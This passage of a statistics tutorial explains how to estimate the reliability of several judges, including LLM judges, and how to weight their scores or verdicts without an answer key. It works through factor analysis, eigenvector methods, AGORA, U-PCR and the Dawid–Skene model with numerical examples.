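| True loading | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

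Better first guesses reduce the number of rounds needed. Grieder and Steiner (2021), in *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, list three: all 1s, each judge's largest correlation with any other judge, and the squared multiple correlation, which is the share of variance in a judge's scores that the other judges' scores predict. Both programs they compared, SPSS and the R package *psych*, use the squared multiple correlation by default. For the panel, it gives 0.57, 0.53, 0.31 and 0.08, which are much closer than zeros to the true communalities of 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.09.

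The result also depends on the stopping rule. SPSS stops when no single communality changes by more than 0.001, and *psych* stops when their sum changes by less than 0.001. In round 10 above, judge 1's communality is still rising while judge 2's is falling. These changes partly cancel in the sum, so *psych*'s rule would stop the loop sooner. On 247 real datasets, Grieder and Steiner found that the two programs assigned at least one variable to a different factor in 42% of cases. Those solutions had several factors and were also rotated, a step that a one-factor panel doesn't need, so the differences for a single quality factor should be smaller.

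Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of their version falls in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* items, and that no method can achieve a better rate across the same class of panels. They have to assume that no judge dominates the factor. If only one judge responds to quality at all, every correlation between judges is zero, so the off-diagonal entries can't be used to identify that judge. A panel with one excellent judge and three poor ones, with loadings of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, comes close to this. The estimate of the excellent judge's loading depends on correlations of 0.01 between the poor ones, which would take tens of thousands of items to measure.

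### Loadings above 1

An estimated loading can exceed 1, which implies the judge's unique variance is negative. Factor analysts call this a Heywood case. Sterzinger, Kosmidis and Moustaki (2026), in *Maximum Softly Penalized Likelihood in Factor Analysis*, also count an estimated unique variance of exactly zero, which would mean the judge measures the factor without error. They list many causes, including outliers, small samples, weak factors, missing data and a wrong model.

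The four-judge panel illustrates two of these. With 100 items, the correlation of 0.18 between judges 3 and 4 has a standard error of about 0.10. If the sample correlation falls below 0.146, the three-judge formula gives judge 1 a loading above 1. This would happen in more than a third of samples even if the other correlations were exact. A wrong model can also produce a loading above 1, with any number of items. If judges 3 and 4 share so many mistakes that their scores correlate at 0.60, the formula gives judge 3 a squared loading of 0.54 × 0.60 / 0.27 = 1.2.

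Fits that use all the correlations together are less fragile. The simulations in *Recovery of Weak Factor Loadings When Adding the Mean Structure* produced Heywood cases in 6.7% of 156,000 solutions, but 98% of the one-factor solutions converged without any. *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* found Heywood cases mainly where loadings were below 0.30 and samples had about 100 observations. It also found them about as often when the fitted model was wrong as when it was right, so their absence is poor evidence that a panel fits the model.

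Capping the offending judge's loading at 1 makes that judge look perfect. Sterzinger and colleagues note that dropping a variable, in this case the judge, often moves the problem to one of those that remain. They prefer to subtract a penalty from the likelihood, the measure of fit that the method maximises. The penalty grows without limit as any unique variance approaches zero, which rules out Heywood cases. It has to weaken relative to the data as the number of items grows, or it would bias the loadings.

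### Covariance or correlation

So far each judge's scores have had variance 1. Raw scores don't, and PCA is very sensitive to the difference. Suppose judge 4, the worst of the panel, spreads its marks three times as widely as the others, with a standard deviation of 3 points against their 1. Its correlations stay the same, but its variance becomes 9 and its covariances triple:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
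|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Judge 2 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Judge 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Judge 4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 9.00 |

The leading eigenvector is now about (0.11, 0.10, 0.08, 1), with eigenvalue 9.21. The combined score is almost a copy of judge 4's marks. Its correlation with quality is only 0.37, compared with 0.9 for judge 1 alone.

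Repairing the diagonal removes most of the error. The repaired matrix has the eigenvector (0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9), in which judges 1 and 4 have equal entries. These entries are in points, so when quality rises by one standard deviation, both judges' marks rise by 0.9 points on average. To get judge 4's loading, we still have to divide its entry by the standard deviation of its marks, which is 3. This gives 0.3.

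Maximum-likelihood factor analysis makes this conversion automatic. Sterzinger and colleagues show that rescaling a variable rescales its estimated loading by the same amount and changes nothing else, which justifies the common practice of analysing correlations. When judges use the rating scale differently, correlations are the safer choice with the other methods too. However, they give a judge who scores nearly every item an 8 the same variance as the other judges, so that judge's few other scores count heavily.

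Covariances are more useful when the judges all predict a quantity in the same units. Dror and colleagues note that an accurate predictor must have nearly the same variance as the truth, so a predictor with far too much or too little spread must have a large error. They also analyse predictors that all come close to the best possible prediction. The covariance matrix is then nearly rank one, with almost equal entries in its leading eigenvector, and the small differences between those entries show which predictors are better. Keeping the diagonal does little harm in this case, because the unique variances are the squares of small errors. But when Dror and colleagues trained ten algorithms on each of 18 prediction tasks, choosing an algorithm by a separate estimate of its error usually gave a better one than choosing by the largest eigenvector entry.

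### Sampling error and the eigengap

All these calculations use correlations estimated from the judges' scores on *n* items. Parisi and colleagues note that the matrix entries have errors proportional to 1/√*n*. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of a correlation *r* is about (1 − *r*²)/√*n*. With 1,000 items, it ranges from 0.015 for the most strongly correlated pair of judges in the panel to 0.031 for the least correlated pair.

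How far these errors turn the eigenvector depends on the eigengap, which for the leading eigenvector is the difference between the two largest eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are close, two directions have nearly the same variance, and a small error can decide which one comes out ahead. Davis and Kahan proved the classical bound in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form for a single eigenvector:

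sin(angle) ≤ 2‖*E*‖ / eigengap.

Here *E* is the matrix of errors in the entries, and ‖*E*‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The original theorem uses eigenvalues of both the true and the estimated matrix, while this version needs only the eigengap of the true matrix. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) interprets the eigengap as the strength of the signal and ‖*E*‖ as the size of the noise.

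The full correlation matrix of the four-judge panel has eigenvalues 2.29, 0.88, 0.56 and 0.27, so its eigengap is 1.41. Suppose that, with 1,000 items, no correlation is off by more than 0.03. Each row of *E* then contains three errors of at most 0.03 and a zero, so ‖*E*‖ is at most 0.09. The bound is 0.18/1.41 = 0.13, which corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees. With 100 items and errors up to 0.1, the angle rises to 25 degrees. If errors reach 0.3, as they easily can with ten items, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the angle.

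The eigenvector often turns much less than the bound allows. If all six correlations are 0.03 too high, for example, it turns by only about 1 degree. But the bound can't be tightened much for all matrices, because Yu and colleagues give a two-by-two example in which it is only twice the true error. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) obtains a better bound for errors that are unrelated to the matrix they disturb.

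This angle measures only the distance from the eigenvector that PCA would find with unlimited items. In the four-judge panel, that eigenvector is 7 degrees from the true loadings, and collecting more items doesn't reduce that gap. With a thousand items, repairing the diagonal may therefore reduce the error more than collecting another thousand.

A small eigengap greatly increases the error in the estimated loadings. In the earlier example of two accuracy judges and two style judges with loadings of 0.8, lowering the correlation between accuracy and style from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the two largest eigenvalues 1.77 and 1.51, a gap of 0.26. The true leading eigenvector still weights all four judges equally. If the sample correlation is 0.1 too high between the accuracy judges and 0.1 too low between the style judges, the accuracy judges get twice the weight of the style judges. Errors of that size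 are normal with 50 items, and in another sample the style judges could get the larger weight.

Weak judges also narrow the eigengap. When *k* judges all have the same loading *λ*, the gap is *kλ*², so halving the loadings cuts it to a quarter, and restoring the same bound takes roughly 16 times as many items. Dror and colleagues exclude predictors whose estimated covariance with the truth is less than a third of the largest or less than 5% of the truth's variance, then recompute everything with the rest. If four or fewer are left, they found that a plain average works better. Adding good judges doesn't remove the sampling error. Parisi and colleagues note that in their simulation, picking the best classifier would be prone to errors of order 1/√*n* even if all the correct labels were known.

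Missing scores reduce *n* separately for each pair of judges. If each judge scores a random half of 1,000 items, two judges have only about 250 items in common, and the standard errors double. Because each correlation then comes from a different set of items, the matrix may have negative eigenvalues, which no true correlation matrix has. Grieder and Steiner report that SPSS stops with an error in that case, while *psych* substitutes a similar matrix that has no negative eigenvalues.

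Filling each gap with the judge's own mean avoids this problem but weakens the correlations. If every judge has scored a random half of the items, a correlation of 0.72 falls to 0.36. The diagonal is then too large relative to the other entries. HeteroPCA corrects this kind of distortion, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the method can work on incomplete data. After the correction, all loadings are too small by the same factor, so their ratios are right. But if judge 1, the best in the panel, has scored a quarter of the items and the others have scored all of them, its estimated loading falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and it drops to third place.

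## From loadings to an item score: how to weight the judges

A loading measures how good a judge is, not how much weight the judge should get, though many methods use the same number for both. Suppose we add an exact copy of judge 1 to the four-judge panel. The copy is as good as the original but adds no information, so the two together should get only the weight that judge 1 had alone. Even when all errors are independent, the best weights aren't proportional to the loadings.

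### The best weights under the one-factor model

Give judge *i* the weight *wᵢ* and add up the standardised scores:

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* = (Σ *wᵢλᵢ*) *Q* + Σ *wᵢeᵢ*.

Quality contributes (Σ *wᵢλᵢ*)² to the variance of the weighted sum of the judges' scores, and the errors contribute Σ *wᵢ*²*uᵢ*, where *uᵢ* = 1 − *λᵢ*² is judge *i*'s unique variance. The noise-to-signal ratio is the error variance divided by the quality variance, and the combined score's correlation with quality is 1/√(1 + ratio).

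To find the weights with the lowest ratio, raise one weight *wᵢ* by a tiny amount *ε*. The signal, Σ *wᵢλᵢ*, grows by *ελᵢ*, and the noise variance grows by 2*εwᵢuᵢ*. If one judge adds less noise per unit of signal than another, we can move a little weight to that judge, keep the signal the same and reduce the noise. At the optimum no such trade is left, so *wᵢuᵢ*/*λᵢ* must be equal for all judges. Therefore

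*wᵢ* is proportional to *λᵢ*/(1 − *λᵢ*²).

In the four-judge panel, with loadings 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, these weights are 4.74, 2.22, 0.94 and 0.33. Judge 1 has three times the loading of judge 4 but gets 14 times the weight, because judge 1 also has much less noise.

With the best weights, the noise-to-signal ratio is 1/*S*, where *S* is the sum of *λᵢ*²/(1 − *λᵢ*²) over the judges. The four judges contribute 4.26, 1.78, 0.56 and 0.10, for a total of 6.70, so the weighted score's correlation with quality is √(6.70/7.70) = 0.933. No judge can lower *S*, so adding poor judges doesn't hurt the best weighting. Judge 4 raises the correlation from 0.932 to 0.933.

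Other ways of combining the same four judges do worse:

| Rule | Relative weights | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.873 |
| Judge 1 alone | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.900 |
| Leading eigenvector | 1, 0.97, 0.85, 0.51 | 0.904 |
| Loadings | 1, 0.89, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.916 |
| Average of judges 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.917 |
| Best weights | 1, 0.47, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.933 |

The plain average tracks quality less well than judge 1 alone because the weak judges add more noise than signal. Judges 3 and 4 supply 35% of the signal but 74% of the noise variance. Under equal weights, a new judge has to be fairly good to help. The average of the first three judges correlates with quality at 0.904, and a fourth judge would need a loading above 0.57 to improve on that, but judge 4's loading is only 0.3.

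Weighting the judges by the leading eigenvector of the full correlation matrix gives a score barely better than judge 1's alone, because the eigenvector's bias towards noisy judges makes the weights nearly equal. Repairing the diagonal gives the loadings, but weighting by them is still suboptimal, and slightly worse than dropping judges 3 and 4 and averaging the other two.

The best weights divide by 1 − *λᵢ*², which is tiny for a judge with a loading near 1, so a small error in that loading can change the judge's weight a lot. If we overestimate judge 1's loading as 0.99, its weight grows tenfold and the correlation with quality falls from 0.933 to 0.908. The loss is mild only because judge 1 really is the best judge.

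A wrong model can do far more damage. In the earlier example where judges 3 and 4 made the same mistakes, the three-judge formula gave judges 1, 3 and 4 loadings of 0.55, 0.98 and 0.49. The "best" weights computed from these loadings put almost all the weight on judge 3, and the resulting score has a correlation of 0.62 with quality, compared with 0.76 for the plain average of the same three judges.

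### The case for equal weights

Psychologists had a similar argument in the 1970s about predicting outcomes such as students' grades from several test scores. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) argued that equal weights lose very little accuracy even when the correct weights are known. The central theorem concerns *k* uncorrelated, standardised predictors whose correct coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer gives the expected loss from using 0.5 for all of them as less than *k*/96 of the outcome's variance. The correct figure is *k*/48, because the mean squared distance from the middle of an interval of width 0.5 is 1/48. For three predictors, that is still only about 6%.

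The four-judge panel falls just outside the theorem's range, because the best coefficients for predicting *Q* are 0.61, 0.29, 0.12 and 0.04, a spread of 0.57. Equal weights lose 11% of the variance. But Wainer advised discarding predictors with small coefficients, then standardising the rest and adding them up. Here that means dropping judges 3 and 4, which recovers most of the loss.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, wrote that the best weights lie at a "flat maximum", where nearby weights give almost the same output as the best ones. For example, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.80 even if *X* and *Y* are unrelated. When predictors are positively correlated, as good judges are, the two sums correlate even more strongly.

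The other reason to use equal weights is that estimated weights contain errors. Dawes reports a study that predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures. When the weights were fitted to all 90 students, the predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with those students' grades. In cross-validation, which tests weights on students who were not used to fit them, the correlation was only 0.57. Equal weights gave 0.60.

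The result was different when researchers used 11 test scores to predict whether 861 psychiatric patients had been diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. The fitted weights reached 0.46 in cross-validation, against 0.34 for equal weights. The patient study had 78 people per predictor, compared with nine in the student study. Both results fit Dawes's estimate that fitted weights break even with equal weights at 15 to 20 observations per predictor.

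Dawes's figure doesn't apply directly to judges, because those researchers knew the outcomes they were predicting. When the outcomes are unknown, the weights have to come from agreement among the judges, and the number of items needed could be quite different.

### How many items the weights need

Ahn works out this trade-off for a panel that fits the one-factor model. Equal weights lose a fixed amount of accuracy, however many items the judges score. Weights estimated from *N* items lose about *κ*/*N*, where *κ* is a constant that depends on the panel. Estimated weights are therefore more accurate on average once *N* exceeds *κ* divided by the fixed loss.

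The fixed loss depends mainly on how much the judges differ. Let *r̄* be the mean loading and *δ* the standard deviation of the loadings divided by that mean. For small *δ*, the noise-to-signal ratio of the plain average exceeds the best possible ratio by a factor of about

1 + ((1 + *r̄*²)/(1 − *r̄*²))² × *δ*².

Doubling the spread in reliability quadruples the excess noise and cuts the number of items needed to about a quarter. For a given relative spread, the excess is larger when the judges are good, because the best weights rise steeply as loadings approach 1.

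For Ahn's five judges, with loadings from 0.4 to 0.8, *δ* is 0.24 and the formula gives a factor of 1.25, close to the exact 1.32. In the four-judge panel the spread is larger, with *δ* at 0.35, and the formula understates the gain, giving 1.75 when the exact factor is 2.08.

With the five judges, estimated weights have a 50% chance of beating the average at 23 items and a 90% chance at 53. These figures come from a slightly optimistic large-sample approximation. In 4,000 simulated datasets, the estimated weights beat the average 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% of the time with 100. If the loadings had half the spread, running only from 0.5 to 0.7, the same chances would require about 90 and 210 items.

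So a few dozen items can be enough when the judges differ a lot, which is fewer than Dawes's rule of thumb would suggest for five predictors. But this holds only if the one-factor model is right. If the model is wrong, adding items won't correct the weights derived from it, whereas equal weights don't rely on the model.

### AGORA: weights for judges who use a rating scale

The linear model treats a mark as a continuous quantity, but a judge with a five-point scale has only five possible marks and may use some of them rarely. Ahn's method, AGORA, replaces the linear model with the graded-response model, which comes from the statistics of educational testing. The probability that judge *i* gives an item of quality *θ* a mark of at least *k* is

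P(mark ≥ *k*) = *σ*(*αᵢθ* − *βᵢₖ*),

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. The discrimination *αᵢ* plays the role of the loading. The thresholds *βᵢₖ* describe how strict the judge is at each step of the scale.

Suppose two judges both have a threshold of 1 for giving at least a 4, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.2. Both give an average item (*θ* = 0) a 4 or more 27% of the time. For an item one standard deviation better, the first judge does so 73% of the time and the second only 31%. A high mark from the second judge is therefore weak evidence of quality.

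AGORA fits the model by alternating between calculating how probable each level of quality is for each item, given the current discriminations and thresholds, and using those probabilities to re-estimate the discriminations and thresholds. A penalty keeps the discrimination of a nearly error-free judge from growing without limit, which would have the same effect as giving that judge a loading of 1. When judges rate several aspects of an item, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA also estimates how the aspects correlate, so that marks for one help to estimate the others.

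An item's score is its expected quality. This is approximately a weighted average in which each judge's weight is *αᵢ*² times a factor that varies by item and is large when the judge's thresholds are close to the item's quality. For example, a lenient judge who gives nearly all good items a 5 can still separate bad items from mediocre ones. That judge therefore gets more weight on bad and mediocre items than on good ones, which fixed linear weights would not allow.

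Ahn tested the method on three sets of items with human ratings: SummEval, the 1,600 news summaries mentioned earlier; Topical-Chat, with 360 replies in conversations; and WMT22, with 19,725 passages translated from English to German. With the 100 random panels described earlier, Ahn applied each method both to all the items and to random subsets of 50. The entries below are average rank correlations with the human ratings:

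| | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Most-agreeing judge alone | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.440 | 0.415 |
| Average without least-agreeing judge | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Leading eigenvector | 0.534 | 0.556 | 0.717 | 0.708 | 0.446 | 0.435 |
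| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA beats the plain average in every column, and did so in at least 95% of the panels on each dataset. The leading eigenvector also beats the average in every column, but by a smaller margin. On SummEval, the single judge that agrees most with the others beats the average too, as judge 1 did in the four-judge panel. On Topical-Chat, using a single judge is much worse than averaging.

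Dropping the judge that agrees least with the others and averaging the remaining four does better than the leading eigenvector in all six columns. With 50 translated passages, it also does slightly better than AGORA. This method is close to what Wainer recommended, except that it uses agreement to choose which judge to discard. For panels of five, removing the worst judge seems to give most of the benefit of weighting.

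With 50 summaries, weighting the judges accounts for about half of AGORA's advantage. Modelling the thresholds alone raises the correlation from 0.518 to 0.527. Allowing unequal discriminations, which weights the judges, raises it to 0.540, and modelling the correlations between aspects raises it to 0.545.

The gain grows when a panel contains very bad judges. Ahn took panels of five or seven models and added eight judges that gave random marks. With 50 summaries, the plain average fell from 0.523 to 0.410, while AGORA fell only from 0.550 to 0.548. A model that misunderstands the instructions could behave like one of these judges, though few people would knowingly include one.

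Weighting also helps some panels more than others, and Ahn shows that the gain can be predicted without human ratings. Ahn treats the fitted model as the truth, simulates marks from it and measures how far AGORA beats the average on them. Across ten real panels per dataset, the predicted gain correlated with the actual gain at 0.97 on SummEval, 0.80 on Topical-Chat and 0.71 on WMT22. In the simulations, AGORA needed 10 to 25 items to match the average. With 25 real items, it beat the average in eight of the ten panels on SummEval and nine on Topical-Chat, but only four on WMT22.

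The same idea works when judges choose between two answers instead of marking each one. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) adds a discrimination for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It warns that if we treat unequal judges as equal, more data can make us more confident in a wrong ranking. In Ahn's tests with 50 summaries, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached a rank correlation of 0.521. Adding discriminations raised it to 0.536, and a paired version of AGORA reached 0.538.

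### U-PCR: weights for numerical predictions

When judges predict a quantity, such as the delay of a flight, the weighted sum has to land close to the true value, not just put items in the right order. Dror and colleagues developed U-PCR, short for unsupervised principal-components regression, for this case. It starts from a general rule that holds even if errors are correlated. The weights *w* with the smallest mean squared error satisfy

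*Cw* = *ρ*,

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the predictions and *ρ* lists each judge's covariance with the truth. We can estimate *C* from the predictions alone, but *ρ* has to be inferred.

Let *g* be the best prediction that anyone could make from the available information, and write each judge's prediction as *g* plus a deviation. If the deviations of different judges are uncorrelated, then

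*Cᵢⱼ* = *g*₂ + *aᵢ* + *aⱼ* and *ρᵢ* = *g*₂ + *aᵢ*,

where *g*₂ is the variance of *g*, and *aᵢ* is the covariance of judge *i*'s deviation with the truth. These are sums, while the one-factor model has products. For judges that all come close to the truth the two nearly coincide, because (1 + *s*)(1 + *t*) is about 1 + *s* + *t* when *s* and *t* are small.

The covariances determine the differences between the entries of *ρ* but not their level. Suppose three judges have pairwise covariances of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. If *g*₂ is 1, the equations give *ρ* = (0.975, 0.925, 0.875). If *g*₂ is 0.8, they give (0.875, 0.825, 0.775), which fits the data equally well. U-PCR tries every value of *g*₂ between zero and the variance of the true values, and picks the one that makes *ρ* most nearly proportional to the leading eigenvector of *C*. This search is one reason the method needs the variance of the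 true values. It also needs their mean, to remove each judge's bias.

With *C* and *ρ* in hand, we could solve for the weights directly. But when the judges are accurate their predictions are almost identical, and solving the equations then magnifies small errors enormously. U-PCR uses only the leading eigenvector *v* instead, with the weights

*w* = (*v* · *ρ*/*μ*) *v*,

where *μ* is the eigenvalue and *v* · *ρ* is the sum of the products of their entries. The term in brackets is a single number, so the judges' relative weights are simply the entries of the eigenvector. The estimate of *ρ* sets the scale of the prediction and, as described earlier, shows which judges to exclude. If the second eigenvalue is more than a tenth of the total variance, U-PCR adds a similar term for the second eigenvector.

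Dror and colleagues also compared U-PCR with the plain average on their 18 prediction tasks. On one task, predicting time spent on extramarital affairs, U-PCR classified accurate prediction as impossible and returned no estimates. On the other 17, U-PCR had a lower error than the average on 12, the same error to two decimals on three, and a higher error on two. The best single algorithm sometimes did much better than either method. On one simulated task, the best algorithm's mean squared error was 3% of the variance of the truth, against 13% for U-PCR and 18% for the average.

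In *Crowdsourcing Regression*, Tenzer, Dror and colleagues (2022) revised the method so that it needs only an upper bound on the variance and always uses two eigenvectors. They tested one version that assumes the judges' deviations are uncorrelated and another that allows a few pairs of judges to have correlated deviations. On the 17 tasks they reported, the first version had a larger error than the plain average on 11, while the second had a smaller error than the average on 14. The stricter assumption probably did badly because the judges were ten algorithms trained on the same data, which are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

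The two papers share many tasks, and the older method did better on some of them. For delays of flights from Austin, the plain average has an error of 58% of the variance in both papers. The 2017 method reduced this to 46%, but both versions in Tenzer and colleagues had an error of 61%. The difference may arise because the older method excludes weak judges before computing the weights, and the newer algorithm as published does not. If so, this is another case where excluding bad judges matters more than weighting the good ones precisely.

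### Returning to the rating scale

U-PCR produces predictions in the right units because it is given the mean and variance of the truth. A factor score has no units, so it still has to be converted to a mark.

To convert an item's estimated quality *θ* into a score, AGORA calculates the mark that each fitted judge would be expected to give it, then averages these marks. The expected marks always rise with *θ*, so the conversion leaves the ranking unchanged. The average weights all judges equally, but reliable judges already have more influence on the estimate of *θ*.

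The table of three judges and five items at the start illustrates what this can and can't do. The correlations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 give loadings of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.36. (Five items are far too few for real estimates.) The best weights then give the following factor scores, along with two ways of converting them to marks:

| Item | Factor score | Mark on the judges' scale | Mark using the human mean and spread | Human score |
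|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.41 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| B | −0.63 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3 |
| C | 0.24 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 4 |
| D | 1.12 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 6 |
| E | 0.68 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 5 |

To put factor scores on the judges' scale, we convert each one to the mark the linear model predicts from each judge, then average the three marks. The result has an MAE of 3.0, the same as the plain average, because the conversion reproduces the judges' generosity. To put factor scores on the human scale, we multiply each one by the standard deviation of the human scores, 1.41, and add their mean, 4, which gives an MAE of 0.18. With an anchor set, we can also fit a straight line from factor scores to human scores.

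Even with the right mean and standard deviation, converted scores vary less than true quality, because the best estimate of an item's quality shrinks towards the average to allow for the judges' errors. In the four-judge panel, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.93, compared with 1 for true quality. Shrinking keeps the typical error small but makes exceptional items look rarer than they are. If quality is normally distributed, 2.3% of items are more than two standard deviations above average, but only 1.6% get an estimate that high.

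## Yes-or-no verdicts: ranking judges by balanced accuracy

A pass/fail judge can wrongly fail a good item or wrongly pass a bad one, so we need two numbers to describe it. Sensitivity, written *ψ*, is the share of good items the judge passes. Specificity, *η*, is the share of bad items it fails. Their mean is the balanced accuracy, *π*.

If 80% of the items are good, a judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time. But its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

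Take an invented panel of three judges, again with 80% good items:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Share of items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Judge 2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Judge 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Judge 2 is lenient and judge 3 is strict. Without an answer key, we see only the last column and how often the judges agree.

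### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene describe each judge by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each verdict for each true category. With two categories, the matrix reduces to sensitivity and specificity. They assume that these probabilities are the same for all items in a category and that the judges err independently.

We don't know which items are good or how often each judge makes mistakes, so expectation–maximisation (EM) estimates both. It starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. One step uses the judges' estimated error rates to work out which items are probably good, and the other compares each judge's verdicts with those results to update the error rates.

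The expectation step calculates how likely each item is to be good. Suppose judge 1 fails an item and judges 2 and 3 pass it. A good item gets these verdicts with probability 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.057, and a bad item with probability 0.9 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.063. Good items are four times as common as bad ones, so the item is good with probability 0.78.

The maximisation step then re-estimates how accurate each judge is. It counts this item as 0.78 of a good item and 0.22 of a bad one. Judge 1's new sensitivity is the sum of the good fractions for the items it passed, divided by the sum for all items. The next expectation step uses the new values, and the two steps repeat until the values stop changing.

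Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". No round can lower the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed verdicts under the model. But *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) points out that EM can stop at different places depending on where it starts, and some of them are far from the best solution. In an extreme case, we start by giving every item a 50% chance of being good. Every judge then seems to pass good and bad items equally often, so the verdicts don't change the estimates and every item stays at 50%.

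Majority vote is the usual starting point, but it can be a bad one. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) constructs a crowd in which most raters are spammers and the majority vote never converges to the truth, while the error of the Dawid–Skene estimate shrinks exponentially.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues use spectral methods to find a better starting point for EM. They split the raters into three groups, average the labels within each group, and estimate the confusion matrices from how the three averages vary together. They prove that one round of EM from this starting point achieves the best possible error rate, up to a logarithmic factor. A simpler spectral estimate is available for two categories.

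### What the covariance of two judges reveals

A pass counts as +1 and a fail as −1, and the truth *y* is +1 for a good item and −1 for a bad one. The class imbalance *b* is the share of good items minus the share of bad ones, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The truth then has mean *b* and variance 1 − *b*² = 0.64.

Judge *i*'s average verdict is 2*ψᵢ* − 1 on good items and 1 − 2*ηᵢ* on bad items. The difference is 2(*ψᵢ* + *ηᵢ* − 1), or 2(2*πᵢ* − 1), while *y* itself differs by 2. We can therefore write the verdict as

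*fᵢ* = *μᵢ* + (2*πᵢ* − 1)(*y* − *b*) + *eᵢ*,

where *μᵢ* is the judge's mean verdict and the error *eᵢ* averages zero on good items and on bad items separately.

This is the one-factor model again, with the truth as the factor. A straight line always fits because *y* takes only two values, so lenient and strict judges don't break the linear model here, although they did when quality was continuous. But the items must really fall into two classes. If some good items are borderline, several judges are likely to fail the same ones, and their errors are no longer independent.

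In the covariance of two judges with independent errors, only the product of the two middle terms survives:

covariance = (2*πᵢ* − 1)(2*πⱼ* − 1)(1 − *b*²).

Parisi and colleagues prove this lemma by adding up the probabilities that two judges agree and disagree. The lemma implies that the off-diagonal covariances have the rank-one pattern and the entries of the eigenvector are proportional to 2*π* − 1, so a judge who guesses at random has an entry of zero.

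In the example, 2*π* − 1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The covariances are

- judges 1 and 2: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.307
- judges 1 and 3: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.205
- judges 2 and 3: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.154.

The three-judge formula gives √(0.307 × 0.205 / 0.154) = 0.64 for judge 1, and 0.48 and 0.32 for judges 2 and 3. The ranking is correct, but each number is 2*π* − 1 multiplied by √(1 − *b*²), which is 0.8 here. Someone who didn't know *b* and assumed equal numbers of good and bad items would calculate judge 1's balanced accuracy as 0.82 instead of 0.90.

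### The Spectral Meta-Learner

After ranking the judges, we still have to classify the items. If we knew every *ψ* and *η*, the maximum-likelihood vote would compare the probability of the verdicts given a good item with their probability given a bad one. A pass multiplies the odds that the item is good by *ψ*/(1 − *η*), and a fail divides them by *η*/(1 − *ψ*). For judge 1, both factors are 9. For the lenient judge 2, a pass multiplies the odds by 2.7, while a fail divides them by 13. The vote passes the item if the combined multiplier from all judges exceeds 1.

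This vote depends on sensitivities and specificities that the eigenvector doesn't supply. Parisi and colleagues get around this with an approximation for judges who are close to random. When *ψ* and *η* are near 0.5, the logarithms of *ψ*/(1 − *η*) and *η*/(1 − *ψ*) are both about 2(2*π* − 1). A pass and a fail then count equally in opposite directions, with a weight proportional to the judge's entry *vᵢ* in the eigenvector. The result is the Spectral Meta-Learner, or SML:

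verdict = sign(*v*₁*f*₁ + *v*₂*f*₂ + … + *vₖfₖ*).

The approximation is very accurate for weak judges but poor for strong ones. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the exact weight is 0.41 and the approximate weight is 0.40. If both are 0.99, the exact weight is 4.60 and the approximate weight is 1.96. So SML gives strong judges too little weight, just as weighting by loadings did for continuous scores.

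In small panels, this hardly matters. In the example, any two judges outweigh the third, so SML always agrees with the majority vote and has the same balanced accuracy, 0.914. The exact vote reaches 0.917, and judge 1 alone reaches 0.900.

SML's gain over the majority vote is larger when one judge is much better than the rest. Parisi and colleagues prove that if all judges but one are equally good and better than chance, SML with the true weights is at least as accurate as the majority vote. Suppose one judge is perfect and eight others are right 60% of the time. The majority vote is then right 83% of the time and SML 99%, while the exact vote would follow the perfect judge and always be right.

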